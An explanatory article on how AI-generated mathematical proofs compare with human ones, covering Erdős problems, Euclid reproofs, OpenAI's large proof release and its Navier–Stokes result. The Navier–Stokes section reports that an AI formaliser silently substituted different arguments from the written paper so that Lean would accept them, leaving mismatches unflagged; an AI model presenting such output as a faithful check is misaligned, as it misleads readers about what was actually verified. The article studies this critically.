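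### What people did with the proofs

Tao separates finding a proof, verifying it and digesting it. For the primitive sets problem, AI tools made the first two very fast. GPT-5.4 Pro took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate who works with Price, then had the proof formalised automatically. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, calls this a rare case in which automatic formalisation was possible.

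Digesting the proof took a few weeks, and the paper was still a work in progress when it came out on 4 May. In a post quoted in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Lichtman called the argument, which took less than a page, a "Book Proof", after the book in which Erdős imagined God keeping the perfect proofs. But he also told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened the proof, and the group developed the language of random chains, which the model had not quite used.

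This made the method much easier to reuse. Alexeev and colleagues proved another conjecture from 1966, about long chains of divisors, and a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the subject. They also found a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. Others used similar methods on a further Erdős problem and on analogous questions about polynomials and permutations. AI did part of this work. A second autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro first proved the result about long chains, but people chose the chain and suggested the key inequalities for Lichtman's theorem. The method has not yet solved a related problem about real numbers that only approximately divide one another, because there seems to be no suitable ordering to build chains on.

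For the unit distance problem, OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it. Daniel Litt says it did not take long to be convinced. Nine mathematicians wrote the *Remarks*, which came out with the announcement. Its bibliography cites a web page consulted on 9 May, which suggests they had at least eleven days. Victor Wang notes that their version takes a few pages and requires only a semester or two of graduate number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer version.

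Sawin noticed that one prime is enough. The model had used many primes, once each, which required carefully balancing their number against the losses from larger systems. It had also built its tower in steps of degree three, although steps of degree two are simpler. The model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering, includes a mention of possible "nuisances" with degree two, but Alon and colleagues say it is unclear why the model chose degree three. They also supplied much of the history, since the model's paper lacked proper citations of closely related work. Sawin explained why the method will probably not settle two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about unit distances in three dimensions. In the first, each small prime helps far less, while the losses from larger systems are about the same as before.

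Gowers would have recommended the model's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals, without hesitation, and Shankar found it well written. But people at OpenAI had already improved the exposition using Codex, the company's coding agent, so we cannot tell how readable the model's first version was. OpenAI says that the mathematicians' companion paper gives a "substantially richer picture" than the original solution.

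Both explanations work largely because they compare the new argument with an old one, so the reader can see a single change and what depends on it. The limit for primitive sets rises to 1.78 again if we go back to always dividing by the largest prime, and the exponent for unit distances falls back towards 1 if we keep the number system fixed. Steiner thought an explanatory proof should allow this kind of variation. Neither model's proof seems to have made the comparison plain, and people who knew the earlier work had to add it.

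The two results differ in how much they explain beyond their own theorems. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether we now understand discrete geometry better. Number theory is evidently more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected, but a proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed new geometric tools, and the counterexample introduces none. The true exponent could still be anything from slightly above 1 to 4/3. In response to the new interest, Senger (2026) released *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, an attempt to lower the 4/3 that had stalled years before.

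Formalisation has made the result here more certain but no easier to understand. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal proof of the unit distance result in 14,831 lines of Lean, less than half the length of another team's version. Both proofs assume two older theorems about towers without proving them.

### How much searching lay behind the proofs

Gowers misheard the news and believed for an evening that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. He does not claim that the model found it this way, and the evidence on whether it did is mixed.

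Price used a single prompt, telling the model not to search the internet and asking for a proof with "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, an online discussion started by the user pr337h4m, reproduces the prompt. The unit distance proof also came from one run, by a general-purpose model. OpenAI says it had not set up the model to search through proof strategies.

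But we don't know how often AI models solve the Erdős problems they are given. Price often gives them these problems, and OpenAI was testing its model on a collection of them without saying how many it failed to solve. Tao warned of survivor bias, since people have started thousands of runs on Erdős problems and report only those that make progress. He described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, published before the unit distance result.

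The success was probably not a fluke, at least for the primitive sets problem. The company Arb Research used GPT-5.4 to generate several more proofs of the same theorem. Participants in the online discussion also reported that a newer model produced answers in about 20 minutes, but they had not checked them, and the solution was already public by then.

The run on unit distances also involved searching. Shankar read the chain of thought and found that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, trying ideas from many areas of mathematics and moving on quickly from each. When it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it worked towards the proof methodically. Gowers cautions that much more thinking may go on behind each step than the text shows.

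Both results are still proofs by an idea rather than by exhaustion. One random chain limits the weight of every primitive set of large numbers, and one calculation covers every system in the tower. The proofs would be the same if a person had found them. The finished arguments leave out the unsuccessful attempts, and a reader loses nothing by not seeing them, whereas the proof about Pythagorean triples consists of its failed cases.

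Gowers suggested a way to measure how far search can get. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving k bits of hints. Someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. Hints for the unit distance problem might include "look for a counterexample" and a suggestion from Sawin to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the full list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof about the number of different distances would need a much longer one. On this view, wide search can find a real idea if a few hints are enough to point to it, but the number of possibilities doubles with every extra bit. Gowers did not expect this to hold AI back for long. He bet that it would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

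## How AI proofs read beside human proofs of the same theorems

Nobody had settled either of these Erdős problems before, so there were no human proofs to compare with the AI proofs. To compare the two kinds, we need theorems that both people and AI systems have proved, preferably independently.

### Ten questions with unpublished answers

In February 2026, eleven researchers, including Abouzaid and Blumberg, published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already solved the questions but had never shared them publicly, so the proofs were very unlikely to be in AI systems' training data. They kept their solutions encrypted for about a week while other people tried the questions with AI, then released the solutions on 13 February.

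The results of this first round are known only approximately. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes it as an informal experiment for which the organisers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that AI systems solved more than half of the questions. The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, puts the number at about seven and adds that most of the solutions involved some human supervision.

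The organisers made the second round stricter by running four AI systems themselves and having experts referee the answers for correctness and exposition. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This total combines the results of all four systems. In a third round, in October, five systems each had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help.

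Nikhil Srivastava, who contributed the fourth question in the first round, gave a public lecture comparing an AI proof with the one he had found with his students. He accepted that the AI proof was correct, but "repulsed" was one of the words he used to describe his reaction to it. He found every step valid and reasonable, but he saw no overall story connecting the steps and kept wondering why anyone would take them.

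His group's proof makes one big jump by restating the problem in terms of a different type of mathematical object. The rest then seems inevitable. The AI proof reaches the same result through a series of smaller steps, without such a jump. The two proofs about sums of two squares differ in a similar way, because only the one that uses norms restates the problem.

This is one mathematician's opinion of one proof, and he was comparing it with his own. People easily come to see their own route to a proof as inevitable. A fairer test would ask specialists who had seen neither proof to choose between them without knowing which was which, much as Mejía Ramos and colleagues had mathematicians choose between arguments about an equation.

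Srivastava does not dislike all AI proofs. He found the story he was looking for in the solution of an Erdős problem, which Orzel thinks was the one about primitive sets. He said there were two obvious ways to begin, and mathematicians preferred the one that allowed elegant tricks early on, but the other one worked. Orzel wonders whether a taste for elegance makes people miss proofs. One of his readers replied that elegance also saves time, because an elegant approach is usually quick to try, and a person can try only a few. If so, an AI system that can easily try many approaches has less reason to prefer the elegant ones, and may more often produce proofs like the one that repelled Srivastava.

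### Reproving Euclid

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared many more proofs in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from definitions, postulates and "common notions" (general principles about equality and size). For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite, including all earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The human proofs and their references came from Thomas Heath's English translation.

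They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of statements that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. Suppose one proof cites propositions 4, 5 and 8, and another cites propositions 4 and 5, a definition and a postulate. The two proofs share two of the five statements cited, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The overlap is 1 if both proofs cite exactly the same statements and 0 if they share none.

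The average overlap was about 0.68 between runs of Opus and about 0.37 between AI and human proofs. We would expect runs of the same model to resemble each other, but different models also generally had more in common with each other than with Heath's text. There was only one human version, so we don't know how much two human geometers working separately would have differed.

About 40% of the citations in Opus's proofs and nearly half of those in Astra's were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Some of the difference is probably because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath often leaves the most basic principles unstated. But even when Li and colleagues counted only citations of other propositions, the AI proofs tended to cite earlier ones than the human proofs did.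 Telling Astra to prefer more advanced propositions made almost no difference.

Proofs with a low overlap may still make the same argument. An AI judge sorted the proofs by comparing their main intermediate conclusions with those in Heath's text. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 18 proofs that it had classed as taking a different route and agreed with every classification, although they found four borderline.

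| Model | Same citations | Same route, different detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 87% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 63% | 35% |

Fable used the same argument as Heath's text for 93% of the propositions, but its proofs averaged 702 words, compared with 314 for Heath's. Astra differed from Heath most often but wrote the shortest AI proofs, averaging 375 words. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the length of an AI proof whether its argument will be familiar.

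In one run, the AI and human proofs of Proposition 5.18 had no citations in common. The proposition says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction, using three earlier propositions:

1. Suppose a + b is to b as c + d is to x, where x is not d.
2. An earlier proposition lets us subtract, so a is to b as c + d − x is to x. Therefore c is to d as c + d − x is to x.
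3. If x is smaller than d, then c + d − x is larger than c. Another proposition then implies that x is larger than d, which is a contradiction. The case where x is larger than d is similar.

The AI proof goes back to the definition of equal ratios, by which a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb (as greater, equal or less) the same way as mc compares with nd. To prove the proposition directly, we have to compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is always greater, and the same is true for c and d. Otherwise we can subtract mb from both sides, which leaves ma and (n − m)b. We already know these compare the same way as mc and (n − m)d.

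This direct argument is about as short as Euclid's and arguably explains more, because it shows how the equality of the first ratios carries over to the new ones. It also avoids Euclid's unproved assumption that a suitable x exists. So a proof that builds from the ground up isn't necessarily harder to understand.

Li and colleagues measured citations and did not test whether readers understood the proofs. They suggest that a proof will be harder to follow if readers have to keep going back to distant statements and working out how they are related. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing readers.

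It is also uncertain how far the results apply to research. The *Elements* was almost certainly in the models' training data, which would tend to make their proofs more like Euclid's. Opus took a different route for about 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs, but for 69% of those with the longest. If this pattern continues in harder mathematics, AI research proofs may differ from human ones more than these do.

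### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of proofs by an internal model. Reported totals differ because some are counts of papers and others are counts of results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives 722 papers on 372 problems. Counts of results also vary slightly, and *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives both 372 and 376.

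OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved roughly one in eleven. No success rate was available for the Erdős problems. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

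The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen papers. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining papers, or about 42%. For the rest, readers had to check the written argument. Even when there is a formal proof, the paper may describe it incorrectly.

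Many specialists found the papers very hard to read. In an article quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

The most detailed account concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove since about 2009. The conjecture is about large systems of equations of the form x − y = b, in numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

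OpenAI's release included a proof with a Lean version. On the first evening, Moshkovitz sent messages about it to her husband, Aaronson, who published them. She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. It mentioned earlier results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She asked GPT-6 Astra what one component was supposed to guarantee, and it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. The central construction struck her as "some alien craziness", and she still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural construction.

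She spent the next few weeks studying the proof with Astra and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she was ready to give a talk presenting what she called her "mental map" of the proof to other specialists. Aaronson announced the talk a day before *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). She now described the main innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can detect mistakes. She had also found two smaller ideas that might be useful elsewhere: a simple quadratic that behaves "like a linear", and a way to bound a probability using harmonic numbers, sums such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

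Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Bill Gasarch, tried something quicker. He asked Claude for a better-written version of the same proof and got one, according to a commentary quoted in another post by theHigherGeometer (2026). The commentator wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. Fortnow's success suggests that at least some of the difficulty was avoidable, but a clearer text does not necessarily show readers what is new in a proof or how its parts fit together. Moshkovitz announced her talk after Fortnow had his new version, so she evidently still thought that specialists needed help with both.

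A proof about the six-dimensional sphere also needed rewriting. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that this sphere has a complex structure, settling a question from 1947. A complex structure is, roughly, a way to label the points in each small region with triples of complex numbers so that the labels fit together smoothly where regions overlap. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers of First Proof, called the paper, which Alpöge wrote with Claude, "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that Phillip Engel then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument.

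Anthropic handled another result differently. One of its models supplied the crucial idea for a faster way to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Anthropic paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to make sense of the model's solution and then write and announce their own version, instead of publishing the model's. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. OpenAI's leaves people racing to explain messy proofs, possibly for little credit, while Anthropic's lets a company choose who explains its results.

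### Poor writing or missing ideas

If these proofs are hard to read only because of how the models write, better writing should fix them. But if the arguments have no organising idea, even a clearly written version will be a long series of steps that nobody can see the reason for.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems write in a way that slows readers down. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that leading models overuse several constructions known to take more effort to read, including unusual word sequences, nouns used as verbs, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the bound the lemma gives". According to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), the researchers blame training that rewards dense and correct text rather than successful communication. But they studied conversations and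 essays rather than proofs, and the effects were smaller in the essays. Awkward sentences also wouldn't explain irrelevant citations or claims scattered across a paper.

The work of Moshkovitz and Engel is better evidence that the problem is the writing, because both could explain a badly written proof without replacing it. Some AI proofs are also clear from the start. Ravi Vakil and two colleagues, who study ways of placing spheres in certain geometric spaces, asked a system built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of a pattern they had noticed. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written". It revealed a structure they had not seen before, which showed them how to prove a much more general result. They sketched the proof of the general result, and the AI system filled in the details.

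Srivastava's example is harder to explain as bad writing. He objected to the choice of steps, so clearer sentences would not have satisfied him. He found the proof lacking the jump to a different type of object. That jump is part of the mathematics, so adding it to the AI proof would produce a different proof.

The line between writing and mathematics is not always this clear. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a baffling AI proof may be equivalent to a more comprehensible one. In the 1980s Letovsky worked on software that recognised familiar patterns in other programs and replaced each with a short reference to a library. We can shorten a proof in the same way by defining a recurring pattern once and then referring to it by name. An editor could do this just to avoid repetition, but the right definition can also be the missing idea, as Cook's was for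 the pigeonhole principle.

Letovsky proposes that one way to measure how comprehensible a proof is is by its length relative to a library of known concepts, and says there may be other measures. Kinyon's answer to Tao's challenge suggests that there are, because it was longer than Krympa's but more illuminating.

The cause seems to vary between proofs. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture contained ideas that its writing obscured, while the proof of Srivastava's question seems to have lacked an organising idea. The *Elements* results are consistent with this, since most of the AI proofs there take the same approach as the human ones but differ in detail.

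Fortnow's new version would allow a direct test. One group of specialists could study OpenAI's paper and another Claude's, then both could try to adapt the argument to a related problem. If the second group did much better, the writing was the main obstacle. If both groups could follow every step but neither could reuse the argument, the proof itself would probably need a better idea.

Such a test should measure what readers can do afterwards, not how easy they found the text. Tao complains that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and hurries past the new ones, but he says an over-polished version could be "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a young man he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he looked forward to reading them.

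Some difficulty in a proof teaches the reader nothing, such as the irrelevant citations Moshkovitz complains about. But a model that rewrites a finished proof to remove such difficulty may also remove useful signs of difficulty, because the finished text doesn't show which steps were hard to find. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Readers can't easily ask an author, because every paper in the release names only "OpenAI", as Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

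## The Navier–Stokes proof whose paper and computer check differ

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about fluids, and released a paper and a formal proof, both supplied by an AI system. The formal proof confirms the theorem, but in at least two places it does not follow the paper, so it does not confirm everything the paper says.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

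The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. Its official statement lists four possible answers, labelled A to D. Under A and B the flow stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. These two versions allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, which Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes as a controversial loophole.

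OpenAI's 165-page paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inwards and shrinks. The vortex's width shrinks faster than its height. Let τ be the time left before the breakdown. The volume of the vortex's core shrinks like τ^(3/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100, and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy scales like τ^(1/2 − 3h), which tends to zero. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

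The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Any flow satisfies the equations if we define the force as whatever balances them, but here that force would become infinite in a ring around the core. The paper adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow, which cancel the infinite part, and then corrects the remaining errors repeatedly until the force stays smooth.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. Scientific American reported that the Lean check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean files as "a formalisation of the argument". OpenAI describes the files more carefully in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper.

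### Two small proofs that changed in translation

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use two short proofs to show why this wording matters. They gave GPT-6 Astra each written proof and asked it to write the same argument in a form that Lean would accept.

One theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. The written proof relies on the false claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. At x = 0 the product is −1 but the expression is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the theorem because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least zero. Astra corrected the factorisation, and Lean accepted the corrected proof. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted a proof could easily conclude that the written one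 was right.

The other theorem is about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that stay the same if we swap rows and columns. The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal, and the theorem says that the trace of A² is never negative if A is symmetric. The written proof changes coordinates so that A has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This does not affect the trace of A², which is therefore the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues. Astra's proof keeps the original table and shows that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, while Astra's gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

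Bastounis and colleagues call Astra's proof "completely different", which is a little strong, since it and the written proof both start from the same formula and end with a sum of squares. But eigenvalues don't appear in Astra's proof, so Lean hasn't checked any of the written proof's claims about them.

Either outcome can occur when the AI system works as intended. The system uses the written proof only as a guide and stops when Lean accepts the result. Nothing tests whether that result resembles the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it.

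This weakens one common reason for formalising a proof. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests that mathematicians who are unsure of a written proof can formalise it to check whether the argument holds. That works if they translate it step by step, as Fukui did with the manuscript about magic squares. If an AI system does the translation, it may repair an error in the argument without leaving any sign of it.

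### Two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean files. Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns a function F on a torus, which we can picture as a square with its opposite edges joined. If F has an average of zero, there is a function φ whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. The lemma bounds φ and its first m derivatives using bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in Lean needs bounds on the first m + 5.

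The difference comes from adding up a series. We can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, where a larger k means a faster oscillation. To get φ, we divide each wave by a number that is never zero but can be as small as about 1/|k|, which may enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by another factor of |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves are no larger than about 1/|k|^(m + 4), and the result is at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, terms of this size have a finite sum but terms of size 1/|k|² do not, so four extra derivatives are just enough. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate of the waves and adds up terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

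The other mismatch is in inequality (10.19), which helps to rule out a different solution that stays smooth forever. To do this, OpenAI has to show that any smooth solution with the same force, the same starting state and bounded energy must agree with the vortex until the breakdown. The proof takes the difference w between the two flows and shows that its energy inside a ball of radius R shrinks to zero as R grows. This requires a limit on how much the pressure near the edge of the ball can contribute.

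Let B measure the size of w in the ball, and let A measure how sharply w varies there. Apart from a constant factor, the limits are:

Paper: (1/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

Lean: (B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)

The paper's limit depends only on B, while Lean's also depends on A, and we can't derive the paper's limit from Lean's. To prove its limit, the paper uses a standard theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, citing an earlier work. The Lean proof needs only a special case that is much easier to prove, but applying it involves the derivatives of w, which is why A appears. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment before the breakdown, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

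### What the computer check certifies

The theorem stands because Lean accepted a complete proof of it, which Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute. They argue that Lean's acceptance is no evidence for Lemma 8.6 or inequality (10.19) as the paper states them, so the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. They say they make no claim about whether the paper is correct.

They go further in their abstract, saying that the Lean proof "does not correspond to" the written one. Two examples from a 165-page paper cannot show how much of it corresponds to the Lean proof. In both examples the Lean files contain a recognisable counterpart to the paper's statement, so the overall plan may well be the same. Bastounis and colleagues also think OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, very likely has similar mismatches, but they have examined it only preliminarily.

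Neither known difference seems to affect the theorem. In Lemma 8.6, F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order. The later parts of OpenAI's paper need a bound for every number of derivatives and do not seem to depend on whether the loss is four derivatives or five. The calculation with waves also supports the paper's version, though Lean has not checked it.

After inequality (10.19), the paper replaces B with a bound that depends on A. The highest power of A is then A^(3/2) in both versions of the inequality. The energy calculation has an A² term on the other side, which grows faster and can absorb the A^(3/2) term, so either version is enough to show that w is zero.

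These differences don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. But a mathematician who applied Lemma 8.6 to a function with exactly m + 4 derivatives would be relying on a statement that only the written argument supports. It would be worse if a lemma in the paper were false, like the factorisation of the cubic, and the Lean proof had avoided it. The theorem would still be proved, but readers would learn a false explanation of it, and Bastounis and colleagues add that future AI systems would too.

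People who formalise a proof themselves often report what they had to repair. The team that formalised the empty hexagon theorem, for example, described the small error it found. Nuccio (2026), in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*, argues that formalising mathematics improves our understanding of it and that the formal text contains this understanding. This is plausible when a person chooses and records each change, but less so for a Lean proof that an AI system produced in 17 hours, unless someone later works out what changed and why.

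OpenAI does not seem to have replied directly and publicly, but it could fairly answer that it promised to formalise only the results. Others who work with formal proofs also say they are valuable mainly because they make theorems reliable. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, posted three days after the criticism, includes the Navier–Stokes result in a list of formalised theorems and says that consistency and reliability matter most to him about mathematics. The differences matter little by that standard, but they matter more by Thurston's, which gives more weight to understanding, because people will try to learn from the paper rather than the computer check.

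### Whether faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much broader claim that faithful automatic translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument begins with a passage that looks easy to translate. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. It then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

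The algebra is fine, but x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so no such n exists, and neither does r. They think a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. But Lean accepts an obvious translation, because its function for finding the smallest number in a set gives 0 if the set is empty. This makes r equal to 1 and the equation true.

In this example, we can easily see that n does not exist, but no program can decide whether n exists for every polynomial equation. The problem is even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. We could solve the halting problem if we could wait forever, by answering "no" until the program stops and then changing the answer to "yes". The answer would eventually be right, though we might never know that it was final. Deciding whether n exists requires one such endless process inside another. Bastounis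 and colleagues make the definition of n more complicated to get problems that require three, four or any other number of levels. When they say "any computational problem", they mean any problem that a fixed number of levels can solve.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on requiring a translator to accept every possible text and always produce either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. No human translator could do that either. Mathematicians also normally prove that a number exists before they use it, and a translator can follow that proof.

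The argument also implies that translating a passage requires proving what it assumes. But a translator could write "if there is a smallest such n, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" without knowing whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues might object that this changes the textbook's meaning by adding a condition. Any reader could see the added condition, though, unlike the 0 that Lean supplies automatically.

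The impossibility result also doesn't explain why the Navier–Stokes paper differs from its computer check. The expression "m + 4" is unambiguous, and no endless process is needed to see that it differs from "m + 5". People can still check that a particular translation is faithful despite the result, just as they can prove that particular programs halt despite the halting problem. A more likely cause of the mismatch is that the AI system only had to find a proof that Lean would accept.

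Getting Lean to accept a research proof has become much easier. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports formalising several results with collaborators in two or three weeks, including a 145-page paper of Armstrong's own that took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. These figures measure speed, not faithfulness, though an author is well placed to notice if the formal version differs from the paper.

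A project at Meta produced much less faithful translations. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find any of these formalised statements without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept the original meaning. These errors were more serious than those in the Navier–Stokes files because they affected the theorems themselves.

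*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) takes a more cautious approach than Meta's textbook project, on which Cabannes had also worked. In each of its 341 tasks, mathematicians write and audit the formal statement, and an AI agent receives the written proof and must produce a Lean proof. This protects the meaning of the theorem but does not by itself ensure that the Lean proof follows the written one. Cabannes found that an agent's success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether it could build the definitions and lemmas missing from the library. This may be another reason why formal proofs depart from papers, since it can be easier to find a different argument than to formalise a missing theorem on which the written argument depends.

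### Comparing a paper with its formal proof

Readers can check the correspondence one lemma at a time. For each lemma in the paper, they need to find the matching Lean theorem and compare the assumptions and conclusions, including details such as the number of derivatives and what each constant may depend on. The lemma is true if the Lean theorem implies it, even if the two statements differ. But when the Lean theorem is weaker, as it is for Lemma 8.6, the lemma still needs its own proof.

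A reader can use Lean to make this comparison by writing the paper's lemma as a new statement and trying to derive it from the theorem already there. If Lean accepts the derivation, the reader only has to check that the new statement matches the paper, and does not have to read the formal proof.

This would show that the lemma is true, but the paper's proof could still be wrong. To test the proof, we can also use Lean to check its intermediate claims. For the cubic, these would include x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)². Lean could not confirm this, because the two sides differ at x = 0, and the failure would expose the mistake. If OpenAI had required a formal proof of every numbered formula in its paper, GPT-6 Astra could not have replaced m + 4 with m + 5 and still met the requirement.

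We should also check that the main proof uses the matching theorems. A set of files could include every lemma in a paper and still prove the theorem in a completely different way. Bastounis and colleagues found a pressure bound in OpenAI's files that Lean checks but that does not seem to contribute to the main result. Lean records which earlier results each proof uses, so a reader can compare these with the results the paper cites, much as Li and colleagues did for Euclid.

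An AI system could instead translate the Lean proof back into English for publication. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check that the English matches the Lean. The translation would still help if it were short enough to compare with the original paper, since more mathematicians can read English than Lean.

AI systems can speed up the comparison too. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches. But Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma or formula to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation. They also say that checking such examples by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. Meta's experience is a good reason not to trust an AI system that reports no differences. We could measure such a system's reliability by changing a few exponents in a copy of the paper and counting how many it finds.

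## The Riemann hypothesis: from 17 million lines to a reader's guide

OpenAI published both a paper and a formal proof of its Navier–Stokes result, so the two could disagree. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that this avoids the problem, because only the formal statement has to match the usual statement of the hypothesis. But anyone who wanted to know why the theorem is true had to start from the code.

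### Zeros on a line

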